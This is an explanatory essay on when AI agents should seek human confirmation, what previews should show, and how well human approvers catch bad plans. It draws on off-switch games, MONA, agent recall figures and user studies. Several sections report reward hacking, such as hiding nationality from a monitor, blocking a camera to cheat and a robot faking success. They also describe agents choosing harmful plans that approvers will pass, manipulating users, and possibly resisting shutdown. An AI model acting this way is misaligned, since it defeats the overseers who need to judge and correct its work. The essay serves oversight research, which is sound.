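If the approver rejects 10% of good plans and passes 20% of bad ones, and the loss from asking, c, is 0.3, the sum is 2.3 and asking gains 3.7. If she passes 80% of bad plans instead, the sum is 5.9 and the gain falls to 0.1. An approver who passes everything makes asking worse than acting without asking by c, because the same plan goes ahead after a delay. One who refuses everything makes it worse by 2 + c. A builder therefore needs to know what share of bad plans real approvers let through, which researchers have measured in experiments.

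Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's answer has nothing to do with the value of the action, asking never beats the better of acting and doing nothing. If the head of IT tossed a coin, for instance, asking would be worth 1, compared with 2 for acting. They also model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Her chance of approving an action is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

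where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she would approve the good deletion 73% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, so asking would gain about 3.6 before its cost. With β = 30, those rates become 58% and 27%, and the gain falls to about 1. It is convenient to assume that people take more care when more is at stake, but someone who answers dozens of similar-looking requests a day may not notice which one is important.

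Some people cannot usefully answer a request for confirmation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the decision to defer depends on the agent's confidence in its own judgment and in the human's. The paper mentions stock trading in milliseconds, where nobody could process the data in time. A trading firm would probably have to approve limits in advance instead.

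The value of b also depends on who receives the request. The head of IT may not know which logs the auditors need, while someone in finance almost certainly would. Sending the question to the right person could help more than refining the rule for when to ask.

### When the agent's estimates are wrong

The 20% in the example is the agent's estimate. An agent unaware of the audit requirement might estimate only a 0.5% chance that somebody needs the logs. It would then calculate that asking gains $150 and costs $300, and delete the logs without asking. If the true chance is 20%, this decision costs the company an average of $5,700 compared with asking a perfect approver.

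Such a trigger fails in the same cases as the forecast. If the agent leaves the auditors out of its forecast, it also underestimates the need to ask, so the person who could have mentioned them never sees a preview. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot can make a disastrous choice even if it knows exactly what the person values, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't. A very confident system could stop deferring to people altogether for a similar reason.

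A fixed rule against unapproved deletions would have worked here, because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. This seems a good reason to keep fixed rules for irreversible actions and use calculations only to add further requests for confirmation, such as asking about the archive move on the day of the bid. The company would get some needless questions about temporary files, but it could add those files to the low-risk list once it noticed the pattern.

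### Learning when to ask

Builders can train a system to decide when to ask, instead of writing the rule themselves. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves a pretrained agent unchanged and adds a separate AI layer. The agent proposes an action at every step, and the layer decides whether to carry it out or ask about it. At the same time, without seeing the layer's choice, the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

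| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The action runs | The action runs |
| AI asks | The action runs | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati designed their game to study what would make an AI ask voluntarily, so the human in it cannot stop an AI that chooses to act. A request also achieves nothing if the human happens to be trusting at the time, just as it would with someone who approves everything.

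One proof shows that, under two conditions, if the AI benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The first condition is that the interaction is a "Markov potential game", which means that whenever either player changes only its own behaviour, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function shared by both players. The second, the "ask-burden assumption", is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often.

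If the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the shared function must have risen by the same amount. The human's payoff changes by that amount plus any separate effect of being asked less. The second condition ensures that this effect is not a loss, so her payoff cannot fall.

A simple way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. This makes the guarantee almost automatic, because anything that raises the AI's reward also raises the human's. But it protects the real person only as far as the reward reflects her interests. Someone has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and if nobody lists deleting the finance logs, the reward contains no penalty for it. A trigger trained this way can therefore have the same gaps as a fixed rule.

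With a shared reward, Overman and Bayati also show that if any safe combination of behaviours exists, the safe one with the least asking and overseeing is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the asking or overseeing by changing its behaviour alone without risking an unsafe action. They also show that if each correction reduces performance on the original task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100ε, so many small corrections could still add up to a large loss.

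Their first experiment used a grid of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava across the paths in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. The penalty was 50 points for stepping in lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. With these penalties, a check on a single step is worthwhile if the chance of stepping in lava is above 0.4%, ignoring any detour. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2% as the players learned which squares were safe.

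The second experiment had 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use simulated email, payment and other tools. The instructions leave out something important. For example, one user asks the assistant to place a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained one copy of a language model to choose between acting and asking, and another to play the human. After training, the AI asked at an average of 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones over ten runs. In the worst run, it asked at 19.3% of the safe steps.

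These rates show that, when trainers already know where the risks are, a language model can learn to ask selectively. The scenarios came with the risky steps labelled and a chance and severity of harm for each. Asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm, so the approver never approved a bad plan (b was 0). Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

### How often agents ask when they should

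A trigger can fail to ask when it should, or ask when it needn't. OpenAI's figures for its agents cover only the missed requests.

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks, such as making purchases and managing email. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

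The system card also states that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the model asked 92% of the time, a 90% reduction would require users to catch nearly every mistake it showed them, unless the estimate gives more weight to serious mistakes or the model asked about those more reliably.

Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, the successor that combined Operator's browsing with other tools. This was about the same as for two versions of Operator, which scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted some confirmations as missing. The agent asked almost every time before critical actions, with a recall of 100% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

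Small error rates add up over a long job. If ten actions need approval and the misses are independent, an agent with 91% recall asks about all ten only 39% of the time, compared with 99% for an agent with 99.9% recall.

Recall alone is not enough to judge a trigger, because an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. A fuller report would also give the share of safe actions that prompted a request, as Overman and Bayati do.

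A newer test, broader than OpenAI's, counts both kinds of error. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, study agents that start useful work before anyone requests it. Their test environment, PROACTIVITY-GYM, has ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days. A language model plays users who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or carry out the action without further confirmation. The score is how often the agent's choice matches the user's preference.

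Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 52.4%, and the other models scored between 39% and 51%. An agent choosing at random among the three options would match about a third of the time. These scores do not mean that agents became worse at asking after 2025, because OpenAI tested whether its models followed a fixed policy, while Oh and colleagues' agents had to work out what each user wanted from earlier interactions. The models also ran without extended reasoning in the main tests, but more reasoning improved GPT-5.6 Sol's work without raising this score much.

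Oh and colleagues also had language models rate how much a user would trust each agent. Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence, although it went too far or not far enough in nearly half the cases. The ratings mostly followed the quality of the work, so a developer who relies on a language model to grade an agent might miss that the agent often acts without asking.

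### Which actions people want to be asked about

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

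| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out, even though Pochampally and colleagues had classed it as only moderately important. They had rated checking the assignment as the highest-stakes task, yet students wanted the fewest requests for it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked about actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. The comparison can't establish which of these factors matters most, because the tasks differed in several ways at once. For example, in the assignment task the agent only identified the file to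 submit, so the student could check its answer before submitting anything.

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but did not count that command as approval of the finished message and thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. A rule that requires confirmation before the final step, as in Operator's instructions, would have addressed this student's objection.

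Most of the students thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept that the agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. If U covers only the results of the action, the off-switch formula leaves out this regret. A builder could include it by subtracting an amount d from the value of acting without asking, which would make acting in the log example worth 2 − d. The agent would then ask about some actions that it correctly expects to go well.

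Some students also minded smaller, unannounced actions. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file in their folder. Pochampally and colleagues propose a visible log of such changes, which would inform users without asking them to approve each one. They also propose letting users set rules by type of action, for example that the agent always asks before sending email and never before searching files. They warn that with too many settings, people may simply allow or block everything.

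Ignoring a user's preference about when to ask can damage trust for some time. Oh and colleagues showed 30 people week-long records of an agent's work. In one, a user tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding language-review sessions to a calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session and a reminder without asking, neither of which conflicts with anything in the calendar. Across the records, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by 1.27 when it went back. When an agent respected the preference, ignored it and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43.

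The same participants accepted 97.8% of help prepared while they were away, even when it needed correcting the next morning, but only 26.7% of correct, unrequested help that competed with what they were doing. This suggests that the cost of asking, c, depends partly on timing, although these were offers of help rather than requests for approval. The storage agent could wait until the head of IT finishes a meeting to ask about the old logs, since keeping them for another hour does no harm.

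## What the preview should show

An approver can judge only what the agent shows her, so the preview has to contain anything that would change her decision. It needs at least four parts, each of which lets her catch a different kind of error: the command as the agent understood it, the plan, the expected results and how uncertain they are, and any irreversible effects.

### One command and four errors

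Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to "clear the inactive accounts out of the sales system". She means the logins of salespeople who have left, because each one still costs the company $50 a month. But salespeople also call their customers "accounts", so the agent might think she means customers who haven't ordered in a year.

Restating the command lets the user catch a wrong goal if the agent rewords it. If the preview reads "Remove 212 inactive accounts", she will probably agree, because it repeats her ambiguous wording. "Delete the records of 212 customers who have not ordered since last October" would stop her at once.

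The plan lets her catch an unacceptable method. Suppose the agent has understood that she means logins and has found 38 that nobody has used for 90 days. It plans to delete them and give each former salesperson's customers to whichever colleague has the fewest, but she would rather assign the customers herself. If the preview showed only the predicted results, she might not notice the problem, because every customer would still have a salesperson.

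Seeing the expected results lets her catch side effects and gaps in the agent's information. Deleting 38 logins would save $1,900 a month, but three of their owners have no leaving date in the personnel records and could be on parental leave. She could check those three names in a minute, but she wouldn't know to check them if the agent reported only that it was 92% confident.

Deleting a login also permanently erases its owner's notes on customer calls. The agent could disable the logins instead, which would save the same money and let her restore any of them later. A separate list of irreversible effects makes unnecessary risks like this easy to see. In a long list sorted by cost, the notes might come last because nobody has put a price on them.

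### Doing what the person means, and checking

*Superintelligence 15* says Bostrom would prefer a genie that tries to understand and obey its user's intentions to one that follows the exact words (p. 149). Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates the danger of literal obedience with an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A machine might paint everything pink to be sure it included anything that could count as a car. It might also paint the cars white, because white paint is cheaper and looks pink under pink light.

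The better a system understands its user's intentions, the fewer bad plans the user has to refuse. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* starts with a machine that doesn't understand intentions at all. If users tell it to cure cancer, they may have to veto plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient, and they have to check every other side effect separately. A machine with some background knowledge of what people care about should rarely propose a plan that kills the patient.

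*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Seth Herd, 2024) combines understanding a command with confirming it, under the name "do what I mean and check". It compares the AI to a good employee who, when first asked for a set of reports, repeats back which reports to prepare, where the information will come from and when they will be ready. The employee also asks before arranging a vacation for the boss, even when quite certain that the boss wants one.

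In the vacation example, the employee understands the boss perfectly but still checks, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make the decision. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study similarly disliked an agent sending an adequate email. Herd also imagines a boss who asks for a new European division. The employee brings the boss the possible plans, since each would open some opportunities and close others.

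Herd favors this approach mainly because developers could build such a system without first working out what humanity values. People could change their minds, order the system to stop, and use its answers to correct its misunderstandings, so a system that was only roughly obedient at first might improve. He estimated that language models already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. Even at 95%, an agent that received 20 commands a day would misread about one a day, so checking would still be useful.

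In a comment under his earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), Herd proposes that the system should ask if it expects consequences above a threshold the user has set, or if it has conflicting ideas of what the user meant. The sales agent might meet neither condition if it was confident that "accounts" meant customers and considered their old records unimportant. A one-line restatement of every command would still expose the mistake, because the agent would write one even when it had no doubts.

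If the agent does have two readings, it can show the manager a case where they differ. Arbital's list of open problems gives the example of training pictures in which every camouflaged tank appears on a sunny day and every empty forest on a cloudy one. The person might want the machine to recognise tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. Asking about a tank on a cloudy day would show whether the person means tanks or one of the other two. Similarly, the agent could name one customer who has stopped ordering and ask whether the manager wants that customer's record deleted.

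Herd became less optimistic in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), though he still thought obedience would be easier to build than human values. One problem is that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction could, like Bostrom's malignant genie, try to stop anyone from replacing that instruction. Developers could rank future instructions above the current one, but then the system would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't follow future instructions once it is off. They could rank shutdown higher still, but Herd described this fix as uncomfortably like "a clumsy hack".

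He also worries about impostors who trick a system into obeying them, people who give foolish or malicious orders, and developers who mix obedience with other training goals. He still recommends that the system predict the outcomes of major requests before it acts, but writes that this would not be foolproof and that its usefulness would depend on how good the predictions are. A commenter objects that obedience does not resolve conflicts between people, so the system itself would need to weigh harm to others. A preview does not resolve those conflicts either if the only person who reads it is the one who benefits from the command.

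### Details the agent doesn't know to mention

In her notes *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace objects that a machine points out a troubling detail only if it already suspects the user might mind. Suppose the sales agent's plan changes 5,000 records and the manager will read about 20 lines. If the agent picks those lines by predicting what would bother her, each effect of the plan falls into one of these groups.

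| The agent's view of an effect | What the agent does | What the preview adds |
|---|---|---|
| She would certainly object | Changes the plan | Little, since the effect is gone |
| She might object | Mentions it | A chance to refuse |
| She wouldn't mind, and the agent is right | Leaves it out | Nothing, but she loses nothing |
| She wouldn't mind, and the agent is wrong | Leaves it out | Nothing, and she approves the harm |
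| The agent hasn't foreseen it | Leaves it out | Nothing |

As the agent learns more about the manager, it should have fewer doubts, and it may make a larger share of its remaining mistakes with confidence. On Grace's argument, a preview could therefore become less useful as the agent gets better at guessing what people want, even if its plans improve.

But an agent doesn't have to choose details this way. In the discussion below Arbital's entry on task-directed AI, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a machine should report all the large effects it expects, even though some of the checks will be unnecessary. The hope is that a machine can learn which effects are large more easily than which ones are bad. The storage agent's list of logs by department worked somewhat like this, since it included the finance logs even though the agent hadn't identified them as important.

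In the same discussion, Paul Christiano doubts that identifying large effects is the easier problem, because he expects any machine that can carry out instructions to need good predictions of its user anyway. Reporting effects by size also works best for disasters. If the only evidence in a dispute with a customer is one former salesperson's call notes, losing them is a tiny change to the database, and the agent would probably leave it out of the preview.

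The manager could ask questions instead of relying on the summary. She might ask who else uses these logins, and learn that an outside accountant signs in with one of them every January. The agent could answer correctly even if it hadn't considered the fact important. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* treats this kind of questioning as part of a larger research problem, making sure a plan is acceptable. Questioning depends on the manager thinking of the right questions and on the agent answering honestly. A standard list could help her with the questions, such as who outside the team will notice the change and what it will prevent the company from doing later.

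She could also ask an independent critic, a person or another AI system, to look for objections. Suppose the agent omits a troubling detail from 20% of its previews, and the critic misses 20% of those omissions. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the agent's, only 4% of previews would have an omission that neither catches. But a critic built on the same language model may have the same mistaken idea of what people care about. In the worst case, it would miss every omission and the figure would stay at 20%. A colleague from another department might be a better critic than a second copy of the agent.

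Random sampling prevents the agent from choosing which details the manager sees. If 50 of the 5,000 changes are mistakes and the software shows her 100 changes at random, she has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it shows her 20, the chance is about 18%. If only one change is a mistake, she has a 2% chance of seeing it in a sample of 100. Sampling is therefore good at revealing a mistake that recurs throughout a plan but poor at finding a single disastrous one. It can also miss harm that isn't visible in any single record, such as a plan that leaves an entire region without a salesperson.

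These replies to Grace are based more on argument than on experiment. They seem to work best together, with a fixed list of large and irreversible effects, some random samples, and time for the approver to ask questions. None of them helps with effects that no one, including the agent, has foreseen.

### When the system picks plans that people will approve

The errors described so far reach the approver by accident. They become much more common if the system chooses plans because she is likely to approve them.

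Suppose an agent has 100 candidate plans. The approver would approve each of the 95 sound ones 90% of the time. The other five are harmful but attractive, and she would approve each of them 95% of the time. If the agent proposes a plan at random, the harmful share of approved plans is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

If the agent always proposes the plan the user is most likely to approve, it picks a harmful one every time, so every plan she approves is harmful. Her judgment is no worse than before, and her approval rate rises from about 90% to 95%, so a company tracking approval rates would conclude that the agent had improved.

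This matters even if a system searches only some of the 100 plans. Suppose it drafts several plans, each with a 5% chance of being harmful, and proposes the one she is most likely to approve.

| Number of drafts | Chance that the proposal is harmful | Harmful share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 40% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% |

An approver who catches most bad plans can still do badly. Suppose she would approve four of the five harmful plans only 5% of the time, but the fifth 95% of the time. If the agent proposes plans at random, just 1.3% of the plans she approves are harmful. If it picks the plan she is most likely to approve, it always proposes the fifth, so every plan she approves is harmful. Builders who test approvers only on a random set of bad plans could easily miss this, so they also need to test them on the most convincing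 bad plans the system can find.

Selecting the plan the approver would like most can also help. If she liked every harmful plan less than the best sound one, the agent would never propose a harmful plan. The outcome depends on whether the plan she likes most is sound, and a more capable system can search a larger number of unusual plans that she may be bad at judging.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a system designed around approval would end up in this position. Yudkowsky expects such a system to seek out a proposal that its user would approve but that would kill the user. Christiano describes a machine that predicts what instructions a person would give and follows them, and he does not expect it to predict instructions that obviously lead to the person's death. He accepts that something may go wrong if a system optimizes its plans so that a classifier won't flag them as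 objectionable, but he thinks this optimization should never happen. So they disagree partly about whether designers can prevent it.

An agent in an ordinary product could end up optimizing for approval in several ways. Developers might have it rank its plans by predicted approval, or train it on which previews were approved. The agent could also keep rewording a rejected plan. If the approver accepts a harmful plan 20% of the time and judges each version independently, the agent has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval in five attempts.

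One robot learned to make a task look complete even though no human was approving its work. A comment under Arbital's list of open problems retells the story, which came from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team demonstrated a task, apparently putting a block into a slot, then trained a robot first to recognise success and then to produce what it recognised. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. Adding data on the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. Similarly, a preview could give the approver evidence that the agent's presentation can't easily affect, such as a list taken directly from the database.

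A system could also influence the approver. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that if a machine's goals depend on what its users do, it has an incentive by default to change what they do. For instance, a machine whose goal is to carry out instructions successfully has a reason to get its users to give it easier ones. The sales agent might steer the manager towards commands that produce plans she readily approves.

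A builder can reduce this pressure by having the agent choose its plan without predicting whether she will approve it, and by using her approval only as a final check. If the choice doesn't depend on how attractive the plan looks, the harmful share in the example returns to about 5%. The builder would also need to limit resubmissions and avoid training the agent on her answers.

### MONA, or rewarding each step by approval

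An agent might also use one approval to make a later one easier to get. For example, the sales agent could get permission to simplify the activity report, then propose deleting logins that the simplified report makes look unused. An agent can learn this in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to the most reward over the whole task. At step t, it learns to maximise

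r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the deletion earns a reward, training also strengthens the earlier step that made the deletion look harmless.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the later rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to maximise only

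r(t) + a(t)

where a(t) is an overseer's estimate of how useful the current step will be later. It can still learn to plan ahead, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer, because it earns nothing for a clever preparation whose purpose the overseer can't see.

MONA is a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

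The second experiment involved loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The monitor rarely penalised this. The MONA agent did not pass on the nationality, and it made about as many correct decisions as it could without it.

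The third was a game on a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in two boxes and score twice. It learned to do this when later rewards counted, but not under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results of a version with a neural network. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

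The approval in that game was calculated from the desired behaviour, so it was much better than most approvers could give. Heath replaced the calculation with a classifier trained on examples. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether MONA works with imperfect approvers. Farquhar and colleagues got better results when they added random errors to the approval, although with large errors the agent needed to count a few later rewards to do well.

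Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. When they scored each rewritten loan application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone. They also warn that if an overseer uses a betting market to predict the reward, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without saying why. A critic who only predicts whether a plan will succeed could mislead the sales manager in the same way.

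MONA only partly addresses selection for approval. It removes the reward for simplifying the activity report to get a deletion approved later. But if the manager approves a whole plan at once, the plan is a single step, and MONA still rewards the agent for finding the plan she likes best, which in the example with 100 plans would be a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a person think the results will be good. They add that letting an agent explain an action before the overseer judges it, as a preview does, can make this kind of single-step cheating more likely.

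Showing people simulated outcomes before they judge an answer might help with single steps. Liang and colleagues, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, propose this for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval, because including them can bring back cheating over several steps. An agent trained on what happened after its plans ran would learn that some attractive plans turn out badly, but it might also learn to tamper with the evidence of what happened.

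MONA may also reduce performance somewhat, since an agent won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. But their advice to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately is useful even without the training method. The sales manager could approve the list of logins first, then the decision to disable them, and finally the new salesperson for each customer. Each request would be simple enough for her to compare with what she already knows, so a harmful plan would be less likely to look attractive.

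## How well people catch bad plans

The value of asking for confirmation depends heavily on the share of bad plans the approver lets through. Few studies have measured that share directly, but several have found conditions in which people miss problems they could have stopped.

### Pilots who accept or refuse a machine's proposals

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" when a machine proposes an action and needs the operator's agreement to carry it out. This is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions about where and how high to fly. Each descent contained a different problem. The pilots often missed it and let the machine go ahead, especially when they were short of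 time.

Some of the problems were faults in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these goal conflicts. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected.

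Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how this can happen. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because their designers assumed that the pilot would want new ones. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots often overlook the deletion because they check only for the change they expected. The head of IT could make the same mistake with the storage agent. Once she sees that the old logs are gone, she has no particular reason to check whether the agent also shortened how long the company keeps new ones.

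Making approval easier can also make errors harder to notice. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson reviews, pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically were less aware of their current altitude and less likely to notice an impossible instruction to descend. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in a clearance makes the pilot handle the numbers, and one-click approval may remove a similar chance to spot a mistake.

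People can also miss an error when the information they need is on the screen. Olson cites another simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In a third study, pilots often followed a planning aid's risky suggestions when the aid did not account for where dangerous weather was heading.

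Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that pilots missed more conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. Trusting the controllers gives a pilot less reason to question a clearance. The effect of distrusting the automation is surprising, because a suspicious pilot ought to check more. But Olson attributes the missed conflicts mainly to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' inability to predict what it would do, and suspicion doesn't help much with either.

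Professional pilots know their aircraft well, so an office worker checking an unfamiliar plan might do worse. Every descent in the experiment also had a conflict, whereas most requests from a working agent are presumably harmless, and people may look less carefully when they rarely find a problem.

### Editing a plan and judging it

With AI agents, people can do more than accept or refuse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The six simulated tasks included paying off a credit card, booking flights and arranging a television repair. The assistant's initial plan was flawed in three of the six.

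He and colleagues compared four versions of the assistant. In one, it wrote and carried out its plan alone. In the others, people could edit the plan, check each action before it ran, or do both. When checking an action, they could approve it, comment so that the assistant tried again, or choose a different action themselves. Participants also said whether they trusted the plan and its execution to produce a correct result. The researchers counted trust in the plan as well calibrated if a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one, and they judged trust in the execution the same way.

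People could repair flawed plans and errors in execution, which improved the assistant's work. But taking part did not make them better at judging when to trust the assistant. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. Involvement also took considerable mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

A person can therefore improve plans on average and still be a poor judge of any particular one. A system that only lets her approve or reject a plan relies entirely on her judgment. Letting her edit the plan also uses her knowledge, but the system then needs to forecast the results again because her changes may cause new problems.

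In the experiment, one kind of flaw in the plans was especially easy to overlook. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step included both buying euros and selling dollars, the assistant might do only one, even though the step would make sense to a person. A tutorial explained how to write the steps, but participants had to remember this while checking everything else. Like the pilots, they had to predict how a machine would carry out an instruction as well as decide whether the instruction was right.

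The participants had no real money at stake, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study appeared. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in such simple plans. That would leave an approver fewer errors to catch, but it might also make the rest harder to find.

### Actions that developers approve without a close look

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents to write software. These agents often ask permission to run a command or open a file. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading files that contain secrets, and changing the settings of live systems. The table shows how many developers often approved at least one of these types of action without close review.

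| Developers | Number | Often approved without close review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 64% |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 105 | 61% |
| Reviewed the code less carefully | 97 | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice | 147 | 70% |
| Reported no incident or concern | 46 | 43% |

Careful reading of code evidently carried over little, if at all, to the agent's actions. The gap between 61% and 67% is small enough that it could be chance. One reason might be that developers can still inspect code afterwards, but when they approve a command they have to predict an effect that may never appear in the code.

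More surprisingly, developers who knew of incidents reported taking less care. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long each developer had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but developers who approve actions freely may run into more trouble and hear of more. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types.

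Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of changes, approved four types of action without close review less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They hypothesize that showing an action's effects before approval would also lead to closer review and better decisions, but they left this for later studies to test.

Approving something without close review can be reasonable. A developer who has watched an agent run the same harmless test fifty times has little to gain from studying the fifty-first request. Wu and colleagues asked people how often they approved actions this way, but did not measure how many bad actions got through. Their results also depend on respondents' memory and honesty, and on screening out careless or automated answers. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions.

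*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, used records of millions of sessions. Wu and colleagues cite its finding that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task.

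Another of Wu and colleagues' untested hypotheses is that people who watch in this way also read requests less closely. Watching works well if a developer can still reverse the mistake when she notices it. For irreversible actions, it has the same weakness as a stop button.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to review requests less carefully as they multiply. A likely cause is habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. Wu and colleagues cite *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), a brain-imaging study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, as evidence that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings. Polymorphic warnings reduce this effect by changing their appearance each time.

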